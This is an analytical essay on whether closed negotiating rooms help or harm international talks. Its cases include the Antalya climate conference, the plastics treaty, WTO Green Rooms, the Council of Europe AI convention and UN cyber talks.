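Supporters of closed rooms could cite that last plenary as evidence that delegates behave badly in public. According to The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026), an eyewitness account by the researcher Jen Iris Allan, everyone walked in knowing that the pact would fail and used the session to decide who would take the blame. The EU asked for the floor almost as soon as Kurum began introducing the pact, and presented its rejection as a moral stand. When Ghana's environment minister spoke for the African Group, Kurum cut her off after about a minute to finish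 his introduction. The group was willing to support the texts despite objecting to parts of them, and wanted to explain that rich countries had not paid what they had promised. The EU's delegation later left the hall for a press huddle while the Arab Group was speaking.

But the failure had already happened in private, so the openness of this meeting did not cause it. The African Group's experience also shows that a right to speak can be of little use. While the group spoke in a webcast plenary, most of the press was outside listening to someone else.

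Closing the drafting rooms had not kept public pressure out of the bargaining. Tuvalu's climate minister had told reporters that language on fossil fuels was a "red line", and the EU's climate commissioner had said there would be a good deal or none. By taking these positions publicly before the last plenary began, both had exposed themselves to criticism if they backed down.

The public counts of countries on each side were also unreliable. Around 130 countries had backed a letter asking for the outcome to reflect an earlier commitment on fossil fuels, and some newspapers described the signatories as a bloc that rejected the pact. Allan notes that only the EU, Panama, Vanuatu, Belize, the Marshall Islands, Norway and a few others objected on the floor. Chatterjee and Kung count more than 100 developing countries on the other side, but they do so by adding up groups, some of which were split.

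The parties did adopt about ten other decisions, on subjects such as just transition, adaptation and climate funds, though most leave the difficult parts for 2027. Herschmann, however, was glad that the pact failed, because she thought the text opened the door to carbon capture and would have been a step backwards. Most arguments about closed rooms rely on whether a conference reached agreement, which is easier to measure than whether the agreement was worth having.

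Some governments objected to informal consultations that they were free to attend. Kurum had also been consulting on how to reform the climate talks. At a mid-conference plenary, Russia complained that the subject already had its own agenda item and that parties had never agreed to move it to a high political level. Egypt said nobody had explained what the consultations were meant to produce, according to Kung (2026), in *Cop 31 presidencies outline mode of work for final stretch of talks*. Britain had heard "strong convergences" in the consultations, but Egypt and India had heard none, and they could not settle the point without an agreed record. The parties left Antalya without a decision on reform.

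### The plastics treaty

The plastics treaty talks follow the order of events described in the usual complaint about informal meetings more closely than the climate talks do. In 2022 the UN Environment Assembly set up a committee to negotiate a binding treaty on plastics, from production to disposal. The committee missed its deadline in Busan in late 2024 and failed again in Geneva in August 2025. More than 100 countries wanted to limit plastic production, while oil producers such as Saudi Arabia and Russia wanted a treaty mainly about waste.

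After formal talks broke down, the committee elected a new chair and moved its work into informal consultations until its next full negotiating session, in March 2027. *The Plastics Treaty Process Needs Greatly Improved Observer Participation* (Boljkovac, 2026) reports that the heads of delegation met without observers in Nairobi in June 2026, and that observers were also to be excluded from the following meeting in Bangkok.

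By August 2026 observers had lost their place in the room, and any chance to speak there, while governments were looking for a compromise. This was probably a greater loss than being shut out of a climate drafting group, because observers at a climate conference can still talk to delegates in the corridor, read the next draft and attend the plenary. A separate meeting of heads of delegation has no open conference around it, so an NGO is unlikely to fly to Nairobi for one it cannot enter. Boljkovac also objects to the idea that observers must first reorganise themselves in a way that suits the chair and the secretariat. Observers formally keep their access to the 2027 session, but governments may have struck the main bargains by then.

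It is not certain that the plastics talks are closed because they failed, since delegates had already spent much of the final days in Busan and Geneva in meetings without observers. In Geneva, the chair's two compromise texts came out of that stage, and neither won consensus. Keeping the heads of delegation behind closed doors therefore repeats an approach that had already failed twice. It might work this time because the meetings are further ahead of the deadline, so governments can explore a trade without having to accept it that night. Nobody can judge whether it has worked until March.

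### Comparing the cases

| Talks | Observers near the end | Governments near the end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen 2009 | Badges cut to a fraction | Fewer than 30 leaders drafted the accord | Conference "took note" |
| Cancún 2010 | Mostly in a separate complex | Consultations open to all parties | Adopted over Bolivia's objection |
| Paris 2015 | Outside the bargaining, able to read drafts | Private bargaining, reports to all parties | Adopted |
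| Glasgow 2021 | Access largely restored after two days | Late coal change by a few large economies | Adopted |
| Antalya 2026 | Outside, no new drafts for over two days | Broad consultations early, patchy ones late | No pact, about ten other decisions |
| Plastics, Geneva 2025 | Outside the final meetings | Chair's texts after closed consultations | No treaty |

Observers were outside the decisive bargaining in all six talks, so their exclusion can't explain why some succeeded and others failed. The table shows that closing the room is not enough to produce agreement, but not whether it is necessary, because no presidency in these talks tried to finish in an open one. Japan's delegate in Bonn may have been right that delegates would only have gone somewhere else if the room had been open.

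Comparing many more meetings would not solve the problem by itself, because chairs tend to close rooms when talks are going badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 negotiations are easy and 50 are hard. If the room stays open, 80% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones succeed, and closing it raises either rate by ten percentage points. Chairs close 10 of the easy ones and 40 of the hard ones. The closed talks then succeed 29 times out of 50, or 58%, and the open ones 36 times out of 50, or 72%. Closing the room looks harmful even though it raised the success rate for both easy and hard talks. The bias runs the other way if chairs close a meeting only when a few words are left to settle, because the private session then gets the credit for work that delegates did in the open.

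So a fair test has to start with why some meetings are open and others are not. *Open or closed meetings?*, by Naghmeh Nasiritousi and Björn-Ola Linnér, addresses this question and sets out to explain how far the climate talks involve non-state actors. In their study, governments and chairs choose whether to open meetings, for reasons that may also affect whether they agree.

The six cases in the table vary more in how presidencies treated governments, but they differ in too many other ways to settle much here either. The two conferences where a presidency lost control of its main text, Copenhagen and Antalya, both ended with many delegations unsure who was writing it. Antalya's presidency had consulted widely at the start, so early consultation does not seem to make up for silence at the end. Copenhagen and Cancún are the most similar pair. Venezuela and Cuba blocked the accord at Copenhagen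 in 2009 but let a text with much the same content pass in 2010 at Cancún, where any delegation could walk into the consultations.

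## Trade talks: states that are left out

Many of the strongest complaints about closed meetings at the World Trade Organization (WTO) come from governments. The WTO has 166 members and decides by consensus, but delegates settle many of its hardest questions in small meetings that most members cannot attend. Kanth (2025), in *WTO*, quoted an African ambassador who said that in talks on reforming the organisation, most members had been "spectators to a process they were never meaningfully part of". Naidu (2025), in *WTO Reform*, criticised the "growing procedural opacity" of the same talks. Naidu works for the South Centre, a policy institute that belongs to developing countries.

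Delegations have been asking for open meetings for more than twenty years. In 2002, fifteen developing countries proposed that any interested member be allowed to join consultations at ministerial conferences, the WTO's top decision-making meetings. The African Group, Bolivia, Cuba and Venezuela made a similar request in November 2017, according to Mohamadieh's *Exclusionary unrepresentative processes behind the MC12 outcome*. The next month, at the conference in Buenos Aires, the Kenyan minister running the agriculture talks called selected trade ministers to a closed meeting. Kanth's *DG promised open-ended meets, but "Green Rooms" galore at MC11* (2017) pointed out that members had repeatedly been promised this would not happen.

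A government left out of a consultation has more at stake than an excluded observer such as an NGO, which loses a chance to advise and report. If members adopt the text, the government may have to change its tariffs, subsidies or patent laws. Jones (2007), in *Regionalism and the Problem of Representation in the WTO*, argues that the stakes rose when the WTO succeeded an older trade agreement, the GATT, in 1995. Members now had to accept the results of a negotiating round as one package and could no longer veto rulings against them in trade disputes. Rulings have counted for less since late 2019, when the WTO's appeals body lost too many members to hear cases. But an excluded government, unlike an observer, can still object in the full meeting and may have an ally who attended the consultation.

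### How a Green Room works

Green Room meetings take their name from the director-general's conference room in Geneva, which holds a little over 20 people. The director-general decides whom to invite. At a ministerial conference, the minister in the chair can also call one, and committee chairs hold similar meetings on their own subjects. Jones puts the usual size of a Green Room meeting at eight to 35 members. Nobody takes formal minutes.

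A deal normally begins among the largest traders and then extends to other members. Under the GATT, the United States and the European Union had to agree before anyone else could, and Japan and Canada usually joined them. In 2007 Jones thought that agreement among these four, known as the Quad, was still necessary but no longer enough. The host of a Green Room has to choose a group small enough to talk frankly and broad enough that the other members will accept what it produces. The result goes to an informal meeting of all heads of delegation, and then to a formal session, where members adopt it by consensus.

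In principle any member can block the text, but the WTO counts only objections from members present at the meeting. In 2004, 33 developing countries that belonged to the WTO or were joining it had no permanent representative in Geneva. A delegate who is present may have received the text only hours earlier and been told that the big economies have already accepted it. Mohamadieh writes that anyone who then asks for a change risks being blamed for wrecking the deal, with richer countries ready to defend it. Some of those countries may also give the objector's country aid or its exports special access to their markets.

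An invented example shows how this pressure works. Suppose a package would leave a small country 2 units worse off, and blocking it alone would lose the country 3 units of aid and goodwill. The country accepts the package because that loss is smaller. If ten countries in the same position block it together and split the 3 units evenly, each loses only 0.3, so all ten would rather block. But the first to speak may lose the full 3 if the other nine stay quiet. The ten therefore need to agree beforehand, and to do that they need to see the text in time.

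### Who gets invited

Jones (2009), in *Green room politics and the WTO's crisis of representation*, describes Green Room meetings of up to 30 members, which critics dislike because they tend to favour large and high-income countries. Jones nonetheless thought such meetings appeared necessary for building consensus in so large an organisation. Similar advantages help decide who chairs WTO committees. Jones and Gai (2015), in *Patterns of Representation in WTO Committee Chairs, 1995–2012*, found that the nationalities of the chairs generally reflected, among other things, the size of each country's mission in Geneva.

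Delegates from the Quad gave a different account, insisting that the director-general controlled the meetings and that the results did not always favour them. Jones suspected that much depended on how neutral and competent the director-general was. It is also fairly easy to include every interested government when a meeting has a narrow agenda and plenty of notice, but much harder when the meeting is called in a crisis. Governments are therefore most likely to be left out on the last nights of a conference, when there is least time to repair the text.

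Even if every meeting had been open to them, the smallest missions would have had too few staff to attend them all. In 2001 the WTO held almost 400 formal and 500 informal meetings, or nearly four every working day. Djibouti, Lesotho, Namibia and Sierra Leone each had one delegate, and many such delegates also covered other organisations in Geneva. The Quad had 183 negotiators in total.

### Coalitions after Seattle

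The 1999 ministerial conference in Seattle collapsed. Its American chair, Charlene Barshefsky, had tried to rescue a declaration in meetings of the Quad and a few selected countries, and delegates from the countries left out complained in public. The breakdown led to somewhat wider access. Patel (2007), in *New Faces in the Green Room*, traced the change through the coalitions that developing countries had been forming.

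At the 1996 conference in Singapore, the inner meetings included 34 of the 128 members. In Doha in 2001 they included only 23, although the organisation had grown, but more than half of these were developing countries, and some came as coordinators of a group. Kenya represented the African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) Group and Tanzania the least-developed countries. At the Hong Kong conference in 2005, Egypt, Mauritius, Zambia, Brazil and Indonesia attended as coordinators. They briefed their groups afterwards, so governments without a seat could learn what was on offer and suggest trades of their own.

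Patel found that economic growth alone could not explain all the new seats. It might explain those of the coalitions that included China, whose share of world output had grown a lot. But the African, ACP and least-developed groups got seats even though their share was no larger than 15 years earlier. Getting organised seems to have helped, though the WTO's leaders also wanted coalitions in the room because their presence made agreements easier to reach and defend. The political scientist Kristen Hopewell similarly argues that Brazil and India gained power at the WTO mainly by leading coalitions, while China's rise owed more to its economy.

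A coordinator is an imperfect substitute for a seat. Some groups rotate the job, but others always give it to the same country, so unhappy members cannot replace the coordinator. Small members may also depend on the coordinator's technical staff and hesitate to challenge it. Richer countries can offer one member aid or market access to break with the group. In Hong Kong, Kenya belonged to both the African and ACP groups but was in the room because its minister was running the agriculture talks. Patel thought a fellow member's presence might keep coordinators honest.

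Several scholars have proposed making the informal consultations official, with about 20 seats shared among large countries and regional groups. Jones compared the tariffs and exports of countries in one such plan and found wide differences within most groups. India might be willing to represent the Maldives, for example, but would be unlikely to accept the reverse. The EU can speak with one voice because its members have merged their trade policies and can compensate those that lose from a deal. Jones preferred to give seats to coalitions that have declared a position on the subject under discussion.

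After 2004, much of the bargaining moved out of the Green Room and into meetings among the biggest economies, namely the EU, the United States, India and Brazil, sometimes with Japan and Australia. Coalition coordinators still represented their member countries in the Green Room, but its meetings mattered less.

### Geneva, June 2022

Mohamadieh's account of the June 2022 ministerial conference is the most detailed case against Green Rooms. It appeared in a magazine of the Third World Network, the campaign group whose account of Antalya was also critical of the organisers. Mohamadieh writes that small groups negotiated every major text. A decision on patents for Covid-19 vaccines grew out of a process that the director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, had run with only four countries. The United States and China settled between themselves which countries could use the decision, while the rest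 of the small group waited.

At about 1:30 on the last night, Okonjo-Iweala and two chairs wrote to delegations asking them to respect the "delicate balance" of the package. They attached four of the seven texts. Under WTO rules, members should normally receive proposals in writing 12 hours before a meeting. The heads of delegation met at around 4:00 and heard the latest changes to a treaty on fishing subsidies read aloud. The conference was over by about 5:00. No delegation spoke in either of the last two meetings.

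Mohamadieh reads the silence as a sign that most members had no real chance to take part. Delegates who were content with the package would also have been silent, so the missing texts are better evidence of exclusion. The coordinators did not always make up for this lack of access. The least-developed countries had nobody in some of the talks on the main declaration, and at least two small delegations asked to join meetings before the conference and did not get in.

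Okonjo-Iweala told campaigners that the war in Ukraine had made small meetings necessary, because some governments would not sit in a room with others. That might explain why organisers kept Russia and its critics apart, but not why they refused two small delegations that had asked to attend. Mohamadieh prefers the practice in UN talks, where small groups are open to all parties. UN talks have not always followed that practice, for example in the climate drafting groups and at Copenhagen.

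The closed rooms did produce results, since members adopted all seven texts, including the fishing treaty, and the WTO has struggled to agree on much since. Defenders can also point out that the GATT completed eight rounds with an inner circle, and that the bargaining argument for small groups applies to trade as much as to climate. The higher settlement rate in private WTO disputes also helps their case, but *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* points out that other members cannot easily observe the settlement terms, which makes it hard to enforce the rules against discrimination.

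Most of the complaints about 2022 concern late texts, unexplained invitations and the lack of a record. The WTO could deal with all three and still hold small meetings. It already has the 12-hour rule, and the director-general could publish a list of invitees without publishing what they said. At a retreat on WTO decision-making, members called for transparency in all processes and possibly a stronger role for group coordinators, according to the WTO's *Takeaways and Follow-up Suggestions from the 8 July Retreat*.

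### Reform talks in small groups

In June 2025 Petter Ølberg, Norway's ambassador, began coordinating talks on reforming the WTO. The talks covered how members make decisions, how to treat developing countries and how to keep competition fair. He discussed these subjects with a group of about 20 delegations. The group's membership could change, and he gave no criteria for it. There was no official record, which he said would encourage candid exchanges.

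On Friday 31 October, Ølberg circulated nearly 12 pages of summary for a meeting of all members the following Tuesday. Members had one working day to read them and consult their governments. Several developing countries said the summaries misreported their positions. Naidu objected most to Ølberg's suggestion that he might issue a report in December "under my own responsibility", since members would have no agreed notes to check it against. Naidu proposed neutral summaries that participants would approve before wider circulation. This would be slower, and delegates might spend the time arguing over the summaries.

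In December Ølberg met all the members, but in four groups on four successive days. Some developing countries called this "divide and rule", according to Kanth, whose sources are mostly anonymous envoys. Every government could now attend a meeting, but each heard only about a quarter of the others, while Ølberg could hear them all. Coalitions could partly make up for this. The African Group had members in all four meetings, so they could compare notes afterwards. A country outside any coalition would have had to ask other delegations what was said.

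At the end of the ministers' meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, Okonjo-Iweala announced "a new WTO way of working". Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026) was more critical, arguing that universal pledges of commitment to the system are worthless if the key players do not act on them. Peter Ungphakorn, who writes the blog, used to work for the WTO secretariat.

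In June 2026 four ambassadors, from Japan, Malaysia, Botswana and Peru, took over the reform talks, each handling one subject. According to Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026), their reports still arrived late, coming out on 22 October for a session of all members the next day, which gave delegations even less notice than in 2025. One expert who read the reports called them "soul destroying". WTO (2026) reported that members at the session asked to receive reports in good time, and that there was support for using small groups alongside the full meetings if the groups were "transparent and representative".

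Talks on other subjects had also stalled. "Are we stuck? Yes," Ølberg told ambassadors on 1 October, according to Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026). He suggested that members invite ideas from outside the WTO, and several delegations agreed. He had spent months discussing reform with about 20 governments at a time, which is compatible with this suggestion because outsiders can send ideas without attending the bargaining. Two months later, Okonjo-Iweala said that substantive negotiations had not resumed in any area, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). The next ministerial conference is due in 2028.

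It is hard to blame the private meetings for this deadlock. Kanth's sources said that the United States had told a small group that ministers in Yaoundé should receive no proposals on decision-making. It could have given the same refusal in front of all 166 members. But nobody can claim that meeting privately made any member more flexible, either.

### Talks among only some members

Because talks among all members are stuck, some governments have negotiated plurilateral agreements, which bind only the members that join. The largest would make it easier for foreign investors to deal with permits and paperwork. Another covers electronic commerce. Supporters see these agreements as a way to build confidence and hope they will eventually apply to all members.

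Participants can finish a plurilateral text without the other members, but they need every member's consent to add it to the WTO's rules. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) reports that 131 members, or 79%, now take part in the investment agreement. They have proposed adding it to the rules twelve times without success, and India alone blocked it at least once. India argues, among other things, that investment is outside the WTO's mandate and that agreements among only some members violate the organization's multilateral character. The status of the electronic commerce agreement is also unresolved.

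Governments join these talks by choice, whereas they need an invitation to a Green Room. Burundi, Chad and Solomon Islands are among the participants in the investment agreement. Peres (2024), in *Transience of (In)Formality*, notes that the participants copied the formal stages of a WTO negotiation, although no WTO rule provides for such talks and some members dispute them. Countries that stay out take on no obligations and can veto the result at the end. Consensus protects India much better here than it protects a small state faced with a Green Room package, because India is big enough to withstand the consequences of saying no twelve times.

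Plurilateral talks can still exclude governments over a longer period. If the rules spread to everyone, late joiners will have to accept a text that others wrote, and some will have stayed out only because they had nobody to send to the talks. This is a smaller loss than being handed a finished package, since a government has years to read the text and can keep refusing it. Plurilateral talks also include more governments than Green Rooms do. For now, the consensus requirement means the majority that wants the agreement is the excluded party.

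The ACP Group, which has 64 members at the WTO, said in a reform paper circulated in October 2026 that plurilateral deals must stay within the WTO's mandate and that the treaty does not make them a fallback when consensus fails. Yet 40 of its members take part in the investment agreement. Trade β Blog describes the group as inconsistent. Another possible explanation is that a group paper has to satisfy everyone, so the 24 members outside the agreement may have moved the text toward their position. Either way, relying on coordinators is risky because a group's official position may differ from what most of its members have chosen to do.

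Participants in the investment agreement could avoid the veto by signing it outside the WTO, as supporters of the landmine ban signed their treaty outside the weapons convention. But they would have to work without the WTO's staff and committees, and the agreement would be less likely to become a rule for everyone.

### NGOs and restricted papers

NGOs have less access at the WTO than at the climate talks because they do not sit in the negotiating bodies. On the first day of the 2022 conference they could not enter the premises, which the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The World Trade Organization after the 12th Ministerial Conference* calls unprecedented at a ministerial. The campaigners had arranged a press conference for that day, and it led to some of the only coverage of lesser-known subjects such as WTO reform.

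The WTO also restricts access to many of its papers when they first circulate. Minutes of the committee that heard Ølberg's appeal on 1 October usually become public after a few months. Until then, outsiders have a short official news story and whatever governments publish themselves, such as the EU's statement. Ølberg's request for outside ideas reached the public through unnamed sources.

In mid-2023, 39 members proposed making WTO documents public much sooner. Trade β Blog describes the idea as forgotten, and notes that those at the October meeting agreed outsiders should contribute more but nobody mentioned the secrecy rules. Experts who receive a proposal months late can comment only after delegates have moved on.

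Earlier release could help the excluded governments as well. Naidu's paper on the reform talks began as notes for developing-country delegations that had to respond to Ølberg's summary within days. An outside analyst who has already read the documents can be a great help to a mission with one or two diplomats, even without attending the meeting. But earlier release would cover only the papers that members officially circulate. Analysts and excluded governments would still not see texts exchanged inside a Green Room.

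## Two technology negotiations: the Council of Europe AI convention and UN cyber talks

Governments closed the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, to observers before they had negotiated any of the text. The talks had not broken down, and nobody had blocked the committee's rules or agenda. In the UN's talks on cyber security, a dispute about observers did disrupt the formal meetings, but the sessions stayed open and single states could decide which organisations got in.

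The AI treaty comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states. It is separate from the EU, though every EU country belongs to it. Countries outside Europe, such as the United States, Canada and Japan, can take part in its negotiations without a vote and sign the resulting treaties.

### How the drafting closed

Between 2019 and 2021 a preparatory committee worked out what an AI treaty might contain. Civil society observers attended all its meetings and contributed suggestions, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023), an article by three campaigners who wanted strong rules. In 2022 a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, took over to negotiate the treaty.

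In September 2022, the committee discussed Schneider's first text, the "zero draft", and set up a drafting group open only to potential parties, meaning the EU and the states that might later join the treaty. The Council of Europe's official report, *2nd Plenary Meeting* (2023), presents this as an ordinary decision. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation with observer status, gave a different account in *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It reported that the United States proposed the group and Canada and Britain supported it, but that the committee never formally agreed and the minutes still recorded the proposal as approved.

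*Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the civil liberties group Statewatch, quotes a report by the news outlet Euractiv that the United States wanted to stop countries' positions from becoming public. Euractiv's unnamed sources also said that the United States had pressured the secretariat, which wanted the country to sign the treaty.

In January 2023 several observers asked the committee to reconsider closing the drafting group, or at least to let them attend without speaking. The Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023) records that four member states supported closer observation. ICC names Slovenia and Austria as sympathetic, but says that everyone agreed to keep the group closed after Britain and the EU suggested it. Whatever happened in September, governments approved the closure in January with the excluded observers present.

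Schneider told the observers that involving outsiders was normal at the Council of Europe but did not entitle them to attend every discussion. According to Verfassungsblog, civil society took part when governments updated the Council's privacy convention, and the closed approach came from the 2001 cybercrime convention.

The group was most likely closed because governments wanted the United States in the treaty. In September Jan Kleijssen, a senior Council official, had spoken of a rare chance to set standards with global reach. The EU also wanted international reach, according to EU Monitor. Most of the largest AI developers outside China are American, so a treaty without the United States would have had less effect on them.

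In this sense, governments excluded observers to keep the United States, a powerful non-member, involved, but it is less clear that they had to. The evidence of American pressure over the closed group comes from unnamed sources, and none of it shows that the United States would have left if observers had stayed. Its better-known threat, a year later, was about private companies.

### What observers kept

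The drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention excluded anyone who could not sign the treaty. By its terms, the rule excluded companies, campaigners, UNESCO and the Council of Europe's own human rights commissioner. Israel had the same observer status in the committee as the NGOs, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, but it could join the drafting group because it was a potential party. Every government in the negotiation had a place in the group, unlike in the World Trade Organization's Green Rooms.

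Schneider proposed a plenary before and after each drafting session, where observers could comment and suggest wording. A few days after each session, they would receive the new text with reasons for the changes, and they could respond until the next plenary. Observers could therefore still comment while the wording was open, but they lost their place in the drafting room and any record of which government had asked for what. This was better access than observers had in the autonomous weapons talks, where the chair consulted them separately from governments.

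The draft also became more public after governments closed the negotiations to protect their positions. In September 2022 some delegations had wanted to publish only a description of it, and only once they had agreed on the main elements. In early 2023, within weeks of the closure, Statewatch published the zero draft, marked "restricted", with written comments from several governments that showed some of their opening positions. The committee itself released revised drafts in February, July and December.

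Digitale Gesellschaft's *Negotiations of Council of Europe [Framework] Convention on AI* (2023), a statement that 11 organisations signed in July 2023, objected to the exclusion of observers from both the formal and the informal meetings of the drafting group. It pointed out that the committee was supposed to strengthen civil society's participation under its own terms of reference. The treaty's official commentary, Council of Europe (2024), describes 68 civil society and industry representatives as "participating in the negotiations together with States", which overstates their role because they could not enter the drafting sessions.

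Even with written reasons for each change, observers missed the discussion itself, and governments could leave their replies unanswered.

### Did closing the room change the treaty?

The published drafts allow a rough test. The first closed session was in January 2023, a few days after Schneider finished his revised draft, so the first two rows below predate the closure.

| Text | Private companies | National security |
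|---|---|---|
| June 2022, zero draft | Covered | Covered, except national defence |
| January 2023, revised draft | Covered | Covered, except national defence |
| July 2023, after the first reading | No separate mention in the article on scope | Exceptions to the principles where domestic and international law already allow them |
| December 2023, after the second reading | Three rival options | Four rival options |
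| 2024, final treaty | Each party must address the risks but chooses how | No duty to apply the treaty |

Several governments had wanted a weaker treaty from the start, although the table makes it look as though the treaty got weaker once observers had left. Article 4 of the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covered both public and private actors. (Statewatch wrongly described it as covering only the public sector.) At the September 2022 plenary, with observers present, some delegations already argued for concentrating on public authorities. In its written comments that month, Britain did not ask for the treaty to cover companies, although several other delegations did in theirs.

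In June 2023, Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down* reported that the United States wanted the treaty to exclude companies unless a country chose to include them, and that the EU opposed this. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from December, listed three options without naming their supporters. One treated all AI activities alike. Another applied the treaty fully to public authorities and called for "appropriate steps" on private actors. The last called on governments to deal with companies "progressively".

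The Council of Europe talks stalled in January 2024 over whether the AI convention should cover private companies. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), the United States and allies including Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign.

Under Article 3 of the final treaty, Council of Europe (2024), each party must apply the rules to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party must address the risks and declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles or by taking "other appropriate measures", a declaration it can change at any time. The observers had asked for binding rules on both public and private bodies, and got them for public bodies but only a weak version for private ones.

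Observers in the drafting room probably could not have prevented this. They already knew what the United States wanted and had said publicly what they thought of it. The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly had also spoken out. By its own account, it had always wanted companies covered, and in April 2024 it complained that the finished draft treated public and private actors unequally. Neither the observers nor the Assembly persuaded governments that preferred a weaker treaty with the United States to a stronger one without it.

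The changes on national security are better evidence that the closure mattered. Observers had asked for the treaty to cover both national security and defence. They could not have succeeded on defence, because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes it from the organisation's work. But the zero draft had not excluded national security as a whole. It only let governments restrict some safeguards on that ground.

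The final wording is closest to one of the four options in the December draft. Under that option, a party did not have to apply the treaty to AI systems that protect "essential" national security interests, if the party used them consistently with international law and democratic institutions. The final text drops "essential" and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that", which reads more like an assumption than a condition. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the result a blanket exemption.

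A lawyer in the room could have objected to those small changes immediately. Observers might have raised them at the plenaries in January and March 2024, but Digital Watch lists no published draft after December, so the wider public could comment only on a version that governments were about to replace. Closed negotiations plausibly did some harm here, but it was modest, because every option under discussion already let governments exempt some national security work from the treaty.

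The zero draft had also banned some uses of AI outright, including certain kinds of social scoring and public authorities' use of biometrics to infer people's emotions. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has no article on banned practices. Schneider and the secretariat prepared this revision after a plenary that observers attended and before the first closed session, so the closed sessions cannot explain the change. The final treaty only requires parties to assess whether they need a ban or moratorium on particular uses.

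The July 2023 draft is also less useful as evidence than it looks. In the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), asterisks mark the articles that the chair, Schneider, had proposed but the committee had not yet discussed. They appear on 21 of the 34 articles, including the one on scope. Much of what changed between January and July was therefore his guess at what governments might accept.

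Closing the talks did not hide the main disagreement, which journalists reported nine months before the talks ended. The talks also stalled in the closed format, and a clause that let each government choose ended the deadlock. Defenders of closed negotiations can still point out that governments with very different laws agreed on a treaty.

### The treaty in 2026

The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed that day. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including 15 of the Council's 19 members outside the EU and five countries from outside Europe, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

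Only the EU has ratified the Council of Europe AI convention, which it did in May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count toward those three.

Three signatories have declared how they will handle private companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to them, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine will use "other appropriate measures". The compromise has therefore not stopped governments that wanted to cover companies from doing so. Governments weakened the text for everyone and have so far received only a US signature, which creates few obligations without ratification.

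### Cyber talks at the UN

Governments used to discuss cyber security at the UN mainly in private meetings of experts from no more than 25 states. In 2021 they began a new round of talks in an open-ended working group that every member state could join. This gave many more governments access, but they could not agree on how to treat companies and NGOs. The dispute kept the group from adopting its programme of work in spring 2022, and it met informally for a time, as the weapons conferences in Geneva later did.

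Under the compromise that April, NGOs with official consultative status at the UN could attend by notifying the secretariat. All others, including companies, had to apply, and any government could keep an applicant out by objecting, without having to give its reasons publicly. In July 2022 governments blocked about 30 applicants, including technology companies and cyber security groups. Russia made most of the objections and Ukraine made a few.

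A government that can veto individual applicants can exclude the organisations it dislikes one at a time and leave a friendly audience in the room. If it closes the meeting instead, it shuts out its friends as well as its critics and has to defend the decision in front of everyone. The number of observers at a session is therefore a poor guide to how independent they are.

The blocked organisations lost the right to attend and speak, but they could still follow the talks because the formal sessions were public and the drafts circulated widely. The chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, partly made up for this loss by holding informal dialogues open to organisations without accreditation. As with side events, governments did not have to attend. The final report does not show whether better access would have improved it, because the group worked by consensus and published no rival options like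 those in the AI treaty's December draft.

The working group finished in July 2025, and a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, has replaced it. The Mechanism keeps the objection rule largely unchanged. Accredited organisations may attend its formal plenaries, speak in a session set aside for them and send written comments, but they have no part in the decisions. Outside specialists may be invited to brief delegates in its two thematic groups, one on threats, norms and law and the other on helping countries build up their defences.

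In March 2026, before the Global Mechanism's organisational session opened, the UN's disarmament office wrote to all governments proposing Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair, and took their silence as agreement. At the opening meeting on 30 March, Russia did not block her election but complained that the letter had deprived other states of the chance to nominate someone, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026). Russia's objection was reasonable, since informal steps can settle a question before the formal meeting opens. WTO members have made similar complaints about Green Rooms.

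Russia also said that consensus applied to everything the Mechanism does, "both political and procedural", including who leads the thematic groups. If other governments accept this, one state could hold up the appointment of the people who run the meetings where outside specialists are most useful. Several delegations at the same session wanted outsiders to support the governments' work without replacing it, but governments could still disagree about how much support to allow.

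### Who briefs governments in private

Companies and research groups hold much of the knowledge that delegates need in technology talks. AI developers know how they train and test their systems, and can see failures that never become public. Security companies watch attacks as they happen on their customers' networks. Ministries can hire experts, but they usually learn about new problems later than the companies.

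As in other talks, companies can lobby their ministries beforehand, and delegates can then repeat the companies' technical claims in a closed session, where no outsider can check them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four companies and six critics speak at an open plenary, so the companies make 40% of the outside contributions. If governments then close the room, and three of the companies but only one critic can get a private meeting at a ministry, the companies' share rises to 75%. Closing the room excludes all outsiders alike, but it favours those who already have contacts at a ministry.

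There is no public record of which companies briefed which delegations on the AI treaty, so its weak clause on companies cannot simply be attributed to lobbying. The United States had its own reason to want a weak clause, since it had no general federal law on companies' use of AI and would probably have needed one to comply. Companies were formally outside the drafting group, but Meta and Microsoft attended the January 2023 plenary, and ICC told its members it would share each draft so they could decide where to get involved. NGOs could do the same with the drafts they received.

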